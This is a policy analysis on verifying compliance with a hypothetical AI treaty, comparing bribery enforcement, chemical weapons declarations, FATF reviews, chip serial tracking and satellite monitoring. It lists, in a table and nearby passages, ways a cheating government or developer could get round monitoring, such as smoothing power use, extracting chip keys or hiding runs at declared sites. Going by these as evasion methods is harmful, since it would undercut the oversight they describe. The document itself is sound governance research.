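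Enforcement has been thin. By the end of 2024, the convention's 46 parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies through criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). That averages about 29 people and 12 companies a year over 26 years. The parties imposed another 201 sanctions through civil and administrative proceedings. Sixteen parties had never reported a sanction. It is hard to believe that none of their companies ever paid a bribe, though some of these parties may have few exporters in corrupt markets. New criminal sanctions against individuals also fell after 2021, from about 30 a year to about 22.

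In 2006, Britain dropped an investigation of one of its own military suppliers. The Serious Fraud Office had been investigating BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker, over sales to Saudi Arabia, and stopped after warnings that Saudi Arabia might end its cooperation against terrorism. Campaigners challenged the decision, but Britain's highest court upheld it in 2008. Two years later, BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to make false statements to the American government and paid a $400 million fine.

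The United States had long been the most active enforcer of foreign bribery laws, until President Trump ordered a pause in February 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025) argued that prosecutors had stretched the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law on foreign bribery, beyond its proper bounds and so impeded foreign policy. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025), linked national security to American companies' "strategic commercial advantages". New cases would need the attorney general's approval, and her new guidelines had to prioritize American interests and "American economic competitiveness with respect to other nations", according to the order as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law*.

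The Justice Department then discontinued about half of its open foreign bribery investigations and ended at least four deferred prosecution agreements early, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Under these agreements, prosecutors hold off on a charge while the company meets certain conditions. Work resumed in the second half of 2025 under guidelines issued in June. By then, the bribery unit had lost a third of its staff and had 22 prosecutors left, according to another law firm, Cahill.

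WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) counted seven Justice Department actions in 2025, two of them against companies. That was the lowest level since the firm began keeping track in 2010. Some enforcement continued. In October 2026, a former sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company, pleaded guilty to a bribery conspiracy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

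In *A Year Later*, Nephew (2026) judged that the pause, the staff cuts and reversals on sanctions had weakened American enforcement and leadership. In *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy*, Carothers (2026) agreed that the administration was erasing earlier gains but saw sources of resilience at home and abroad. The administration's argument about competitors has some basis. China never joined the convention, so American exporters can lose contracts to rivals who face less risk of prosecution. But every party could make the same argument, and if all of them acted on it, nobody would enforce the ban.

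This case should worry anyone who relies on national law to verify an AI treaty. Congress did not amend or repeal the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, and its maximum penalties stayed the same, so a foreign government that checked only the statute would have noticed no change. The president announced that he was pausing enforcement, but an administration that wanted to protect an AI developer could quietly leave enforcement posts vacant and open no investigations.

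Other countries can sometimes act when the home government will not. anticor.world (2026), summarising an OECD study, counts 31 foreign bribery cases that several countries resolved in coordination between December 2008 and March 2026, starting with the case against the German company Siemens. The European Union could likewise fine an American developer that sells models in Europe, but it would need evidence. In bribery cases, evidence often comes from banks and officials in several countries, whereas the evidence for an undeclared training run may all be in one building.

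### The diesel emissions case

Volkswagen's deception failed because someone outside Germany measured the cars' emissions. The company's software recognised the official laboratory test, ran the pollution controls fully during it, and reduced them on the road. Germany's vehicle authority approved the cars based on such tests. European researchers had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides in traffic than the limits allowed, but regulators did not look for cheating software.

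In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers from West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads. They drove with measuring equipment in the boot and found that a Volkswagen Jetta's emissions were 15 to 35 times the American limit. Californian and federal regulators pressed Volkswagen for more than a year before it admitted deceiving them in September 2015. Germany then ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars, and prosecutors in Braunschweig fined the company €1 billion in 2018.

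The German authorities had reasons to go easy on Volkswagen, since it is one of the country's largest employers and the state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of its votes. But their long failure to catch the company does not prove favouritism, because American regulators had also approved the cars and missed the software for years. Unlike Germany's officials, the Americans had no national champion to protect once they saw the results. Germany enforced the law after the company had confessed, when protecting it would have achieved little.

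Just as a foreign regulator could buy a Jetta from a dealer and drive it, a foreign regulator can test an AI model that a developer sells abroad, and may find dangerous abilities that the home regulator missed. But it cannot determine the size of the training run from the model's answers or test a model that the developer never releases.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments both describe AI as a contest and a danger. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and China's 2017 plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on classified tests of models that could help with cyberattacks. The order invites developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release but does not compel them, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic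 Complexities*. China's official AI safety framework, which a standards committee updated in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of models for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and does not oblige companies to disclose training runs.

Each side also doubts the other's motives. Before a Trump-Xi summit, McGuire wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommended pressure through export controls. Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, an argument officials in Washington can easily take for an attempt to get American technology. The Asia Society points out that when American developers cooperate with their government, Beijing may conclude that they have become part of the national security state. A government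 that expects the other to cheat will see less value in enforcing honestly itself.

Neither country has an independent regulator that could overrule political leaders about a valued developer. The American government's main experts on testing models work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models only if developers volunteer them and cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. If the administration treated a verification authority this way, the authority could hardly convince foreign governments that it would report an American developer's false declaration.

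China's main regulator of AI services, the Cyberspace Administration, has more power over companies because it can keep their services off the market. But its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department, and the agency answers to a party commission. Other bodies handle industry, research, policing and military risk. The Asia Society sees the same gap in both countries, where the people who understand advanced models are not the people with authority. Each government could therefore blame a false declaration on a lack of capacity, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had chosen not to build that capacity.

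The American and Chinese governments both depend on developers. Besides the Pentagon's contracts, American nuclear weapons laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top secret setting since April 2024. In China, the military runs "rapid response groups" in cities such as Shenzhen that look for useful commercial technology and connect it with military users. Chinese local officials also want successful companies for growth and prestige, and may protect them from the central government.

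However, developers do not always get what they want. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of War while other agencies relied on its models. Chinese companies have reportedly resisted a new state agency's attempts to inventory their data, which suggests that even Beijing might have trouble getting a complete list of training sources.

Both governments have punished powerful technology companies before. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 over privacy. China fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021 for abusing its market power, and the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion in 2022 over its handling of data. But in these cases both governments were protecting their own customers, markets or political control, not giving up an advantage because a treaty required it. The United States had already reserved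 a right to refuse chemical inspections.

The most likely failure in either country is that the authority asks too few questions, because that can happen without a conspiracy. In the United States, signs of this would probably appear in budgets, resignations and court filings. China's leaders could relax enforcement through an internal party instruction that outsiders never see, though they could also impose strict enforcement faster than Congress could.

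### Reasons to enforce honestly

Fear of the technology is probably the strongest reason for a government to check its own developers. The release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is skilled at cyberattacks, seems to have "spooked" the Trump administration into talks with China, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. A government that thinks a hidden training run could produce a model nobody can control gains little or nothing from shielding the developer, so G in the formula becomes small or even negative.

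Fear gives a government more reason to investigate its developers than to share what it finds. Officials might search a developer's offices, learn exactly what it trained and then send the treaty body a false figure because the model was highly capable. The implementing act could make that harder by requiring the national authority to forward each company's declaration unaltered, with any comments attached separately. Officials who falsified the record would then be breaking domestic law.

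Rival developers have an interest in fair enforcement at home. If Developer B has declared its runs and paid for inspections, it will resent a competitor that did neither, and it may hire engineers who know what that competitor did. China also has several competing developers, so this pressure could arise there. The companies might still agree that weak enforcement helps them all against foreign competitors. But Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. At least some of them seem willing to accept limits that would also bind their rivals.

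Courts offer limited help when a government chooses not to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's refusal to enforce a law. British judges accepted the decision to drop the BAE case. A court can more easily order officials to perform a specific duty, such as sending a declaration abroad by a certain date, so the statute should contain as many such duties as possible.

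Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and will not overrule its central leadership, but they can punish local officials when the leadership wants them to. In 2018 a court in Shanxi province jailed officials from the city of Linfen who had tampered with air quality monitors. If the leadership valued an AI treaty, it could use the courts in the same way against city officials who hid a local developer's training runs.

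A free press raises the chance of discovery. American newspapers revealed both the removal of CAISI's head and the pause in its reports. Chinese journalists could not safely publish a similar story about the Cyberspace Administration, given its links to the propaganda department. Outsiders can still learn something from public records. In March 2026, a Hong Kong newspaper reported that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had dropped a former head of the military's science commission from its list of members. But a missing name gives little indication of why the person fell from favor, and a secret training run may leave no public record.

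These reasons are strongest when a treaty asks each government to control something it already fears. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes that the two countries pursue AI safety "in parallel", which Sheehan calls a modest and pragmatic approach. If they began with models that could help terrorists make biological weapons, neither government would gain much by shielding a developer. Downs and colleagues would warn that success there would not prove that the same officials would report a training run that put their country a year ahead.

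## How other parties could tell

If a government hid such a run, the other parties would have to find out from abroad. They could read its laws and enforcement figures, compare its declarations with another state's, question it about the gaps, or gather evidence without its help. The first method relies most on what the suspected government chooses to publish, and the last relies on it least.

### Grading enforcement as well as law

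Foreign lawyers can read most implementing legislation quickly, and the OPCW keeps a table of which countries have it. But a law that forbids private companies to make nerve agents does little to restrain a state's own security services. In 2025 the OPCW recorded that Russia's laws covered all the initial measures, yet the US State Department has accused Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme and of using chemical weapons twice in recent years, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*.

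Some of the OPCW's favorable ratings are also old. It last updated its entry for Comoros in 2011 and its entries for Kiribati and Niue in 2010, and all three still count as fully covered. A missing law is weak evidence that a state intends to break the treaty. Syria had no implementing legislation on record in 2025, but neither did Kenya, Jamaica or the Bahamas, which nobody suspects of making chemical weapons.

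The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, had the same problem with banking laws. Since 2013 it has given each country two sets of grades. The technical compliance grades show whether the country's laws match the FATF's 40 recommendations. The effectiveness grades cover 11 outcomes, such as whether criminals actually lose their money. Each outcome is graded high, substantial, moderate or low.

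Experts from other governments grade each country. They read its statutes, then spend about two weeks there questioning prosecutors, police, regulators and banks. They ask how many cases prosecutors opened and won, how much money the courts confiscated, and whether the cases match the country's main risks. If most of the dirty money comes from drug cartels, the country gets little credit for a hundred petty fraud convictions.

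The two sets of grades can differ widely. In 2022 the FATF reported that about half of the 120 countries it had assessed had the rules needed to identify the real owners of companies, but only 9 per cent were doing so effectively. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade on this outcome. Congress passed a law in January 2021 that made companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury issued a regulation exempting every company formed in the United States. Anyone who read only the statute would have missed the change.

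Peer reviewers for an AI treaty could ask how many company declarations the national authority questioned, how many it corrected, how often its staff visited data centres and how many of its posts were vacant. Similar questions would have revealed the American pause in foreign bribery cases.

A lack of penalties could mean that developers are honest, but a lack of corrections is more suspicious, since even honest companies make mistakes on forms. In 2024 the OPCW made 200 industry inspections, and in 108 of them its inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Another three visits went to plants that were not open to inspection, because of errors in their declarations. If AI filings needed more information equally often, the chance that ten in a row would need none is about 1 in 2,400. Developers have large legal departments and may well file more carefully than chemical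 plants, but an authority that had never sent a filing back should be able to explain why.

Peer review still depends on the government under review, which supplies most of the statistics and knows when the reviewers will arrive, so it can open many cases the year before. A country may also get good grades despite a serious problem. Britain received some of the FATF's best grades in 2018, although its National Crime Agency thought criminals might be laundering hundreds of billions of pounds a year through the country. And a review of the whole system can miss one protected company. A national authority could earn a high grade by being strict with 30 small developers while leaving Developer A alone.

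### Comparing two states' figures

When a chemical crosses a border, the exporting and importing governments both declare the shipment, so the OPCW can compare their figures without trusting either of them. It counts a transfer discrepancy only when the declared export and import differ by more than the chemical's reporting threshold.

Even so, most of the larger transfers fail to match. The figures for 2019 come from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), and those for 2023 from the OPCW's report on its work in 2024:

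| Year of trade | Schedule 2 and 3 transfers | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

Hardly any of these discrepancies are likely to come from smuggling. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* lists the usual causes, and many are clerical. An official may enter kilograms or litres in a box meant for tonnes. "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. Cargo that leaves in late December and arrives in January is counted in one year's exports and the next year's imports, which creates a discrepancy in both years.

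Other mismatches arise even when both governments follow their own rules. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting country counts mixtures with more than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical, while the importing country counts only those above 30 per cent, so the first declares 25.8 tonnes and the second 21. In another, both countries ignore any company that trades less than a tonne. The exports go through several small firms and the imports through fewer, larger ones, so the exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing country 2.6.

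A single cargo can produce three discrepancies. If the exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under the mixture's own registry number, and the importer declares its two ingredients separately as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes, none of the three entries matches another. Goods that pass through a third country or a free port can also cause discrepancies, because officials may name the wrong destination or never learn of the shipment.

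The OPCW writes to the states concerned, but a state can reply that it has checked its records and found no error, which leaves the discrepancy unresolved. Honest trade causes so many discrepancies that one caused by diversion would be hard to notice. Suppose that 1 per cent of trading relationships involve diversion, that diversion always causes a discrepancy, and that honest trade causes one 70 per cent of the time. Finding a discrepancy then raises the probability of diversion from 1 per cent to only 1.4 per cent.

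Schedule 1 chemicals have a much better record. States declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sending and receiving states had reported 28 of them. It helps that the trade is tiny, but the procedure is also different. Both governments must normally notify the OPCW of each Schedule 1 shipment 30 days in advance, whereas for the other schedules they send yearly totals afterwards.

An AI treaty should therefore track chips the way the convention tracks nerve agents, shipment by shipment. The exporting government could declare the serial number of every advanced chip, and the importing government could declare the same numbers once operators install the chips in a cluster. Because chips are counted individually, the two declarations would not differ because one used litres and the other kilograms, and chips at sea at the end of the year would show up as in transit.

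Suppose one country declares that it exported 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, and the importing country declares clusters containing 92,000. The other 8,000 might be spares in a warehouse, broken, or already resold abroad. They could also complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a year. If the two governments had exchanged only totals, the importer could offer any of the innocent explanations and the inquiry might end there, as it does with chemicals. If they had also exchanged serial numbers, the importer would have to say where each chip was, and inspectors could ask to see a few dozen.

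The exporter also has to record where chips are shipped, which can differ from where the customer is billed. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for about 18 per cent of its revenue, but shipments there made up less than 2 per cent. A customs office that relied on invoices would have recorded far more chips going to Singapore than were shipped there, even if nobody had broken any rules.

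Serial numbers would not help where no second government makes a declaration. Chips that Huawei designs and has made in China may never cross a border. Most of the chips that American developers use come from factories in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and could not easily join a treaty. The IAEA has applied safeguards in Taiwan for decades under a special arrangement involving the United States, so a solution is possible, but China would have to tolerate it. Without a solution, the treaty body would have little to compare with the American government's count of the chips in America.

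### Twelve years of questions about Syria

When no other state has figures to compare with a government's, the treaty body can keep asking that government to explain its figures. The OPCW did this with Syria for more than a decade.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under pressure from Russia and the United States, and to avoid air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). A few weeks earlier, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, had killed roughly 1,400 people. Syria declared 41 chemical weapons facilities at 23 sites. Other states removed all the declared chemicals in 2014 and later destroyed them. Some people took this as proof that Syria had no chemical weapons left, but Al-Bab (2025) points out that the OPCW had certified only what Syria had declared.

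The OPCW formed a Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. Whenever the team found a gap or contradiction that Syria could not explain, it opened an "outstanding issue" and closed it only after receiving enough information. By the end of 2024, it had opened 26 issues and closed seven. The other 19 involved possibly large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

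The questions did extract some information. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites, work on six more warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions. But it seems to have conceded points only when it had to. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in Barzah, a district of Damascus. When they returned six years later, they still got no new technical information about it.

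The best evidence of hidden weapons was that Syria used them. In April 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Lataminah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. If Syria had given up all its sarin in 2014, it could not have dropped any in 2017 without making or acquiring more. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what remained, and Syria did not comply.

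In April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office in the organisation. They had never done this to a member before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The suspension did not change Syria's behaviour, and throughout 2024 the government still refused to admit the investigators whose job was to identify the attackers.

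President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025 with the new government's help. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a report from May, indicates how much the old declaration had left out. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been part of the programme. Its teams had visited over 20 of these and thought at least four should probably have been declared. They had found warfare agents in buried barrels and, in May, dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

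On 15 June 2026 the new government amended the declaration to add facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*). The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). In October, Syria's state news agency reported that around 100,000 documents had been handed to the OPCW (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

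Even a willing Syrian government could not resolve every question quickly. In January 2026 the OPCW visited sites near Aleppo from which 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army had to investigate its own people. Two months later, threats in the region forced the OPCW to withdraw its staff temporarily.

Outsiders had good reason to doubt Syria's declaration within about a year, but they could start establishing the facts only after 12 years and a change of government. Parties to an AI treaty could not wait that long, because AI capabilities change fast and a developer can easily delete its logs.

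Iraq shows why the other parties should be wary of acting on doubt alone. In early 2003, UN inspectors had a long list of unanswered questions about Iraq's old chemical and biological weapons, and the American government treated them as evidence of a hidden arsenal. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, largely without keeping records that could prove it.

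A treaty could instead attach modest, reversible consequences to questions that go unanswered for too long. For example, if Developer A's government had not explained a gap after 90 days, the other parties could withhold their own detailed declarations from it or delay chip exports until it did. This would cause some unfair delay for an honest government with poor records, but it would at least begin to penalize a dishonest one before anyone had proved the case. Syria faced no serious penalty until 2021.

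### Evidence that bypasses the government

Other parties can also look for evidence outside the suspected government's control, and large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100 chips need about 140 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. A site of that size has its own substation and long rows of cooling units, which analysts can count in commercial satellite images. Since late 2025, the research group Epoch AI has published estimates of data centres' power based on such images and on building permits.

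Smaller sites are harder to identify, because a hall with 5,000 chips needs about 7 megawatts, no more than many factories. Pictures also cannot show what the chips are doing. Electricity use gives a clue, because thousands of chips in a large training run pause together to exchange results, which makes the site's power demand rise and fall. But batteries or dummy calculations can smooth out these swings. A utility company in the suspected country holds the best meter readings, so the government there could falsify or withhold them.

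Whistleblowers can explain what the chips were for. Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the Soviet germ weapons programme. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret nuclear plant. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of speaking out in a given year, a figure invented for illustration. If 14 people know, as in South Korea's enrichment experiments, the chance of a leak is about 7 per cent within a year and about 25 per cent within four years. If 200 people know, it is 63 per cent in the first year. A frontier training run probably involves hundreds of people, although most might not know what their government had declared. A harsh secrecy law could also keep all 200 quiet, because it would frighten them all at once.

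Informants can lie or be wrong. Before the Iraq war, a defector code-named Curveball invented stories about mobile germ laboratories, and American officials believed them. A treaty body would need to check an engineer's claims against physical evidence.

Devices on the chips could in principle provide that. The simplest check location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds cannot be more than 500 kilometres away. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that lets customers track their chips' location in this way, but installing it is optional. Someone could also extract the chip's secret key and use another machine to reply.

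Recording what a chip computes is much harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check whether training the model as the developer described would produce the same snapshots. Nobody has deployed such a system for a treaty. A chip's owner also has plenty of time to attack it. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract keys from the secure areas of server processors and also undermine the protection of Nvidia's chips.

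Distrust is another obstacle. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold in China contained back doors. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a monitoring device that an American company designed, and Americans would feel the same about a Chinese one. The two sides would have to design the device together or let each other take samples apart.

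| Source | What it can reveal | How mature it is in 2026 | How a cheat could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large sites and their approximate power | In regular use | Use many small sites, or a declared one |
| Electricity data | Total use, and perhaps signs of training | The meters exist, but foreign access does not | Smooth the demand, or falsify the readings |
| Whistleblowers | What a run was for and who knew | Proven in other fields, but no AI treaty protects them | Threaten staff, or tell few people |
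| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | On the market, but optional | Extract the key |
| Records of a chip's work | Whether a declared run took place as described | Research and early prototypes | Tamper with the hardware, or use chips without the device |

For the next few years, other parties would therefore have a fairly good idea of how many chips a country was running at large sites, but a poor idea of what it was using them for.

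### What a clean result is worth

Since none of these sources is decisive, the other parties would have to combine them. A hypothetical example shows how little a clean declaration can add. If 200 of 1,000 governments are cheating, the chance that any one of them is cheating is 20 per cent. All of them file declarations. The declarations look clean for 95 per cent of the cheats, who fill in the forms carefully, and for 99 per cent of the honest governments, a few of which make mistakes. That leaves 190 cheats and 792 honest governments with clean declarations, so the chance that a government with a clean declaration is cheating is still about 19 per cent.

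Now add a fairly poor independent check, which misses 60 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest. It still does far more than the declaration:

| Evidence so far, all clean | Cheats remaining | Honest governments remaining | Chance that one of them is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The government's declaration | 190 | 792 | 19% |
| Plus one independent check | 114 | 752 | 13% |
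| Plus two | 68 | 715 | 9% |
| Plus three | 41 | 679 | 6% |

This works only if the checks fail for different reasons. If all three used the same meter readings from a state-owned utility, three clean results would be no stronger evidence than one, and the chance would stay at 13 per cent.

Partial overlap is nearly as damaging. Suppose half of the cheats can evade every check, for example by training in a hall they had declared for military use, while each check catches 80 per cent of the other half. Any single check still misses 60 per cent of all cheats, so it performs as well as before when tested alone. But after three clean results, 96 cheats remain instead of 41, and the chance of cheating is 12 per cent.

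Satellite images and electricity data both measure power, so a secret run at a declared site looks normal in both. An engineer who worked on the run would still know about it. Parties with a limited budget should therefore prefer a whistleblower channel to a second way of estimating power, even if the channel produces information less often.

After clean declarations, one check would flag 76 cheating governments and 40 honest ones, so about a third of those flagged would be innocent. A flag is therefore enough to justify an inspection or a list of questions, but not a severe penalty.

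The result also depends on how suspicious each party was at the start. A government that put the chance of cheating at 50 per cent would still put it at 19 per cent after a clean declaration and three clean checks, close to where the more trusting government was before any check. Washington and Beijing could have the same evidence about each other as the other parties have, reason correctly from it, and still disagree with them about whether to keep the treaty.

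### Certifying states

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose attaching trade consequences to such judgments. An International AI Organization would certify states, not companies. Its reviewers would examine whether a country's regulation and enforcement met agreed minimum standards, while the country's own officials would still supervise its developers. Developers would therefore not have to show their methods to foreign inspectors, although the organisation could monitor firms directly for states that wanted it to.

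Certified states would pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state might eventually have to adopt these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Normally, punishing a treaty violator requires many states to agree to act, and each is tempted to leave the task to the others. If certification required these restrictions, states would instead have to coordinate to leave a violator unpunished.

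Aviation shows that the idea can work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades other countries' aviation authorities instead of inspecting every foreign airline. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico's authority, and Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in 2023.

Certification is particularly useful after a case like Syria's because other parties can refuse a state a certificate if it has not answered their questions, whereas to punish it they usually have to show that it cheated. Certification would also give a government more to lose by shielding Developer A. In the earlier formula, making the treaty five times as valuable through access to chips and markets would deter a government as much as raising the yearly chance of discovery from 10 to 50 per cent.

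The import ban would be very hard to apply, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car or write its dashboard software. A ban on AI services and chips would be more practical but narrower. The import ban could also conflict with trade agreements, a problem discussed in an appendix to the proposal.

Like the FATF's grades, a certificate covers a country's system of regulation, so it could miss a single exception made by a government that otherwise runs a good system. Losing the certificate would hurt the country's whole economy, which gives officials who discover the exception more reason to keep quiet. The proposal also leaves out AI that states build under their own authority for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues argue that civilian rules are more urgent and easier to agree on, and could be a testing ground for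 military ones. In the meantime, the exclusion would leave the same loophole as the exemptions in current AI laws.

The most serious difficulty is that powerful countries may escape penalties. The FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The list has included Pakistan, Turkey and South Africa, but never the United States, despite its low grade in 2016. An AI organisation might likewise refuse a certificate to a small country with a rented data centre but hesitate to refuse one to the two countries whose developers matter most.

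Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation's board represent states with and without leading developers, and that a small group of states be able to start before others join. A group that included the European Union, Japan and India would have a market that American and Chinese developers could not easily ignore. But its members would depend on those developers' models and on American chips. If they had to choose between cutting off American AI and giving up their own certificates, some would probably leave the scheme.
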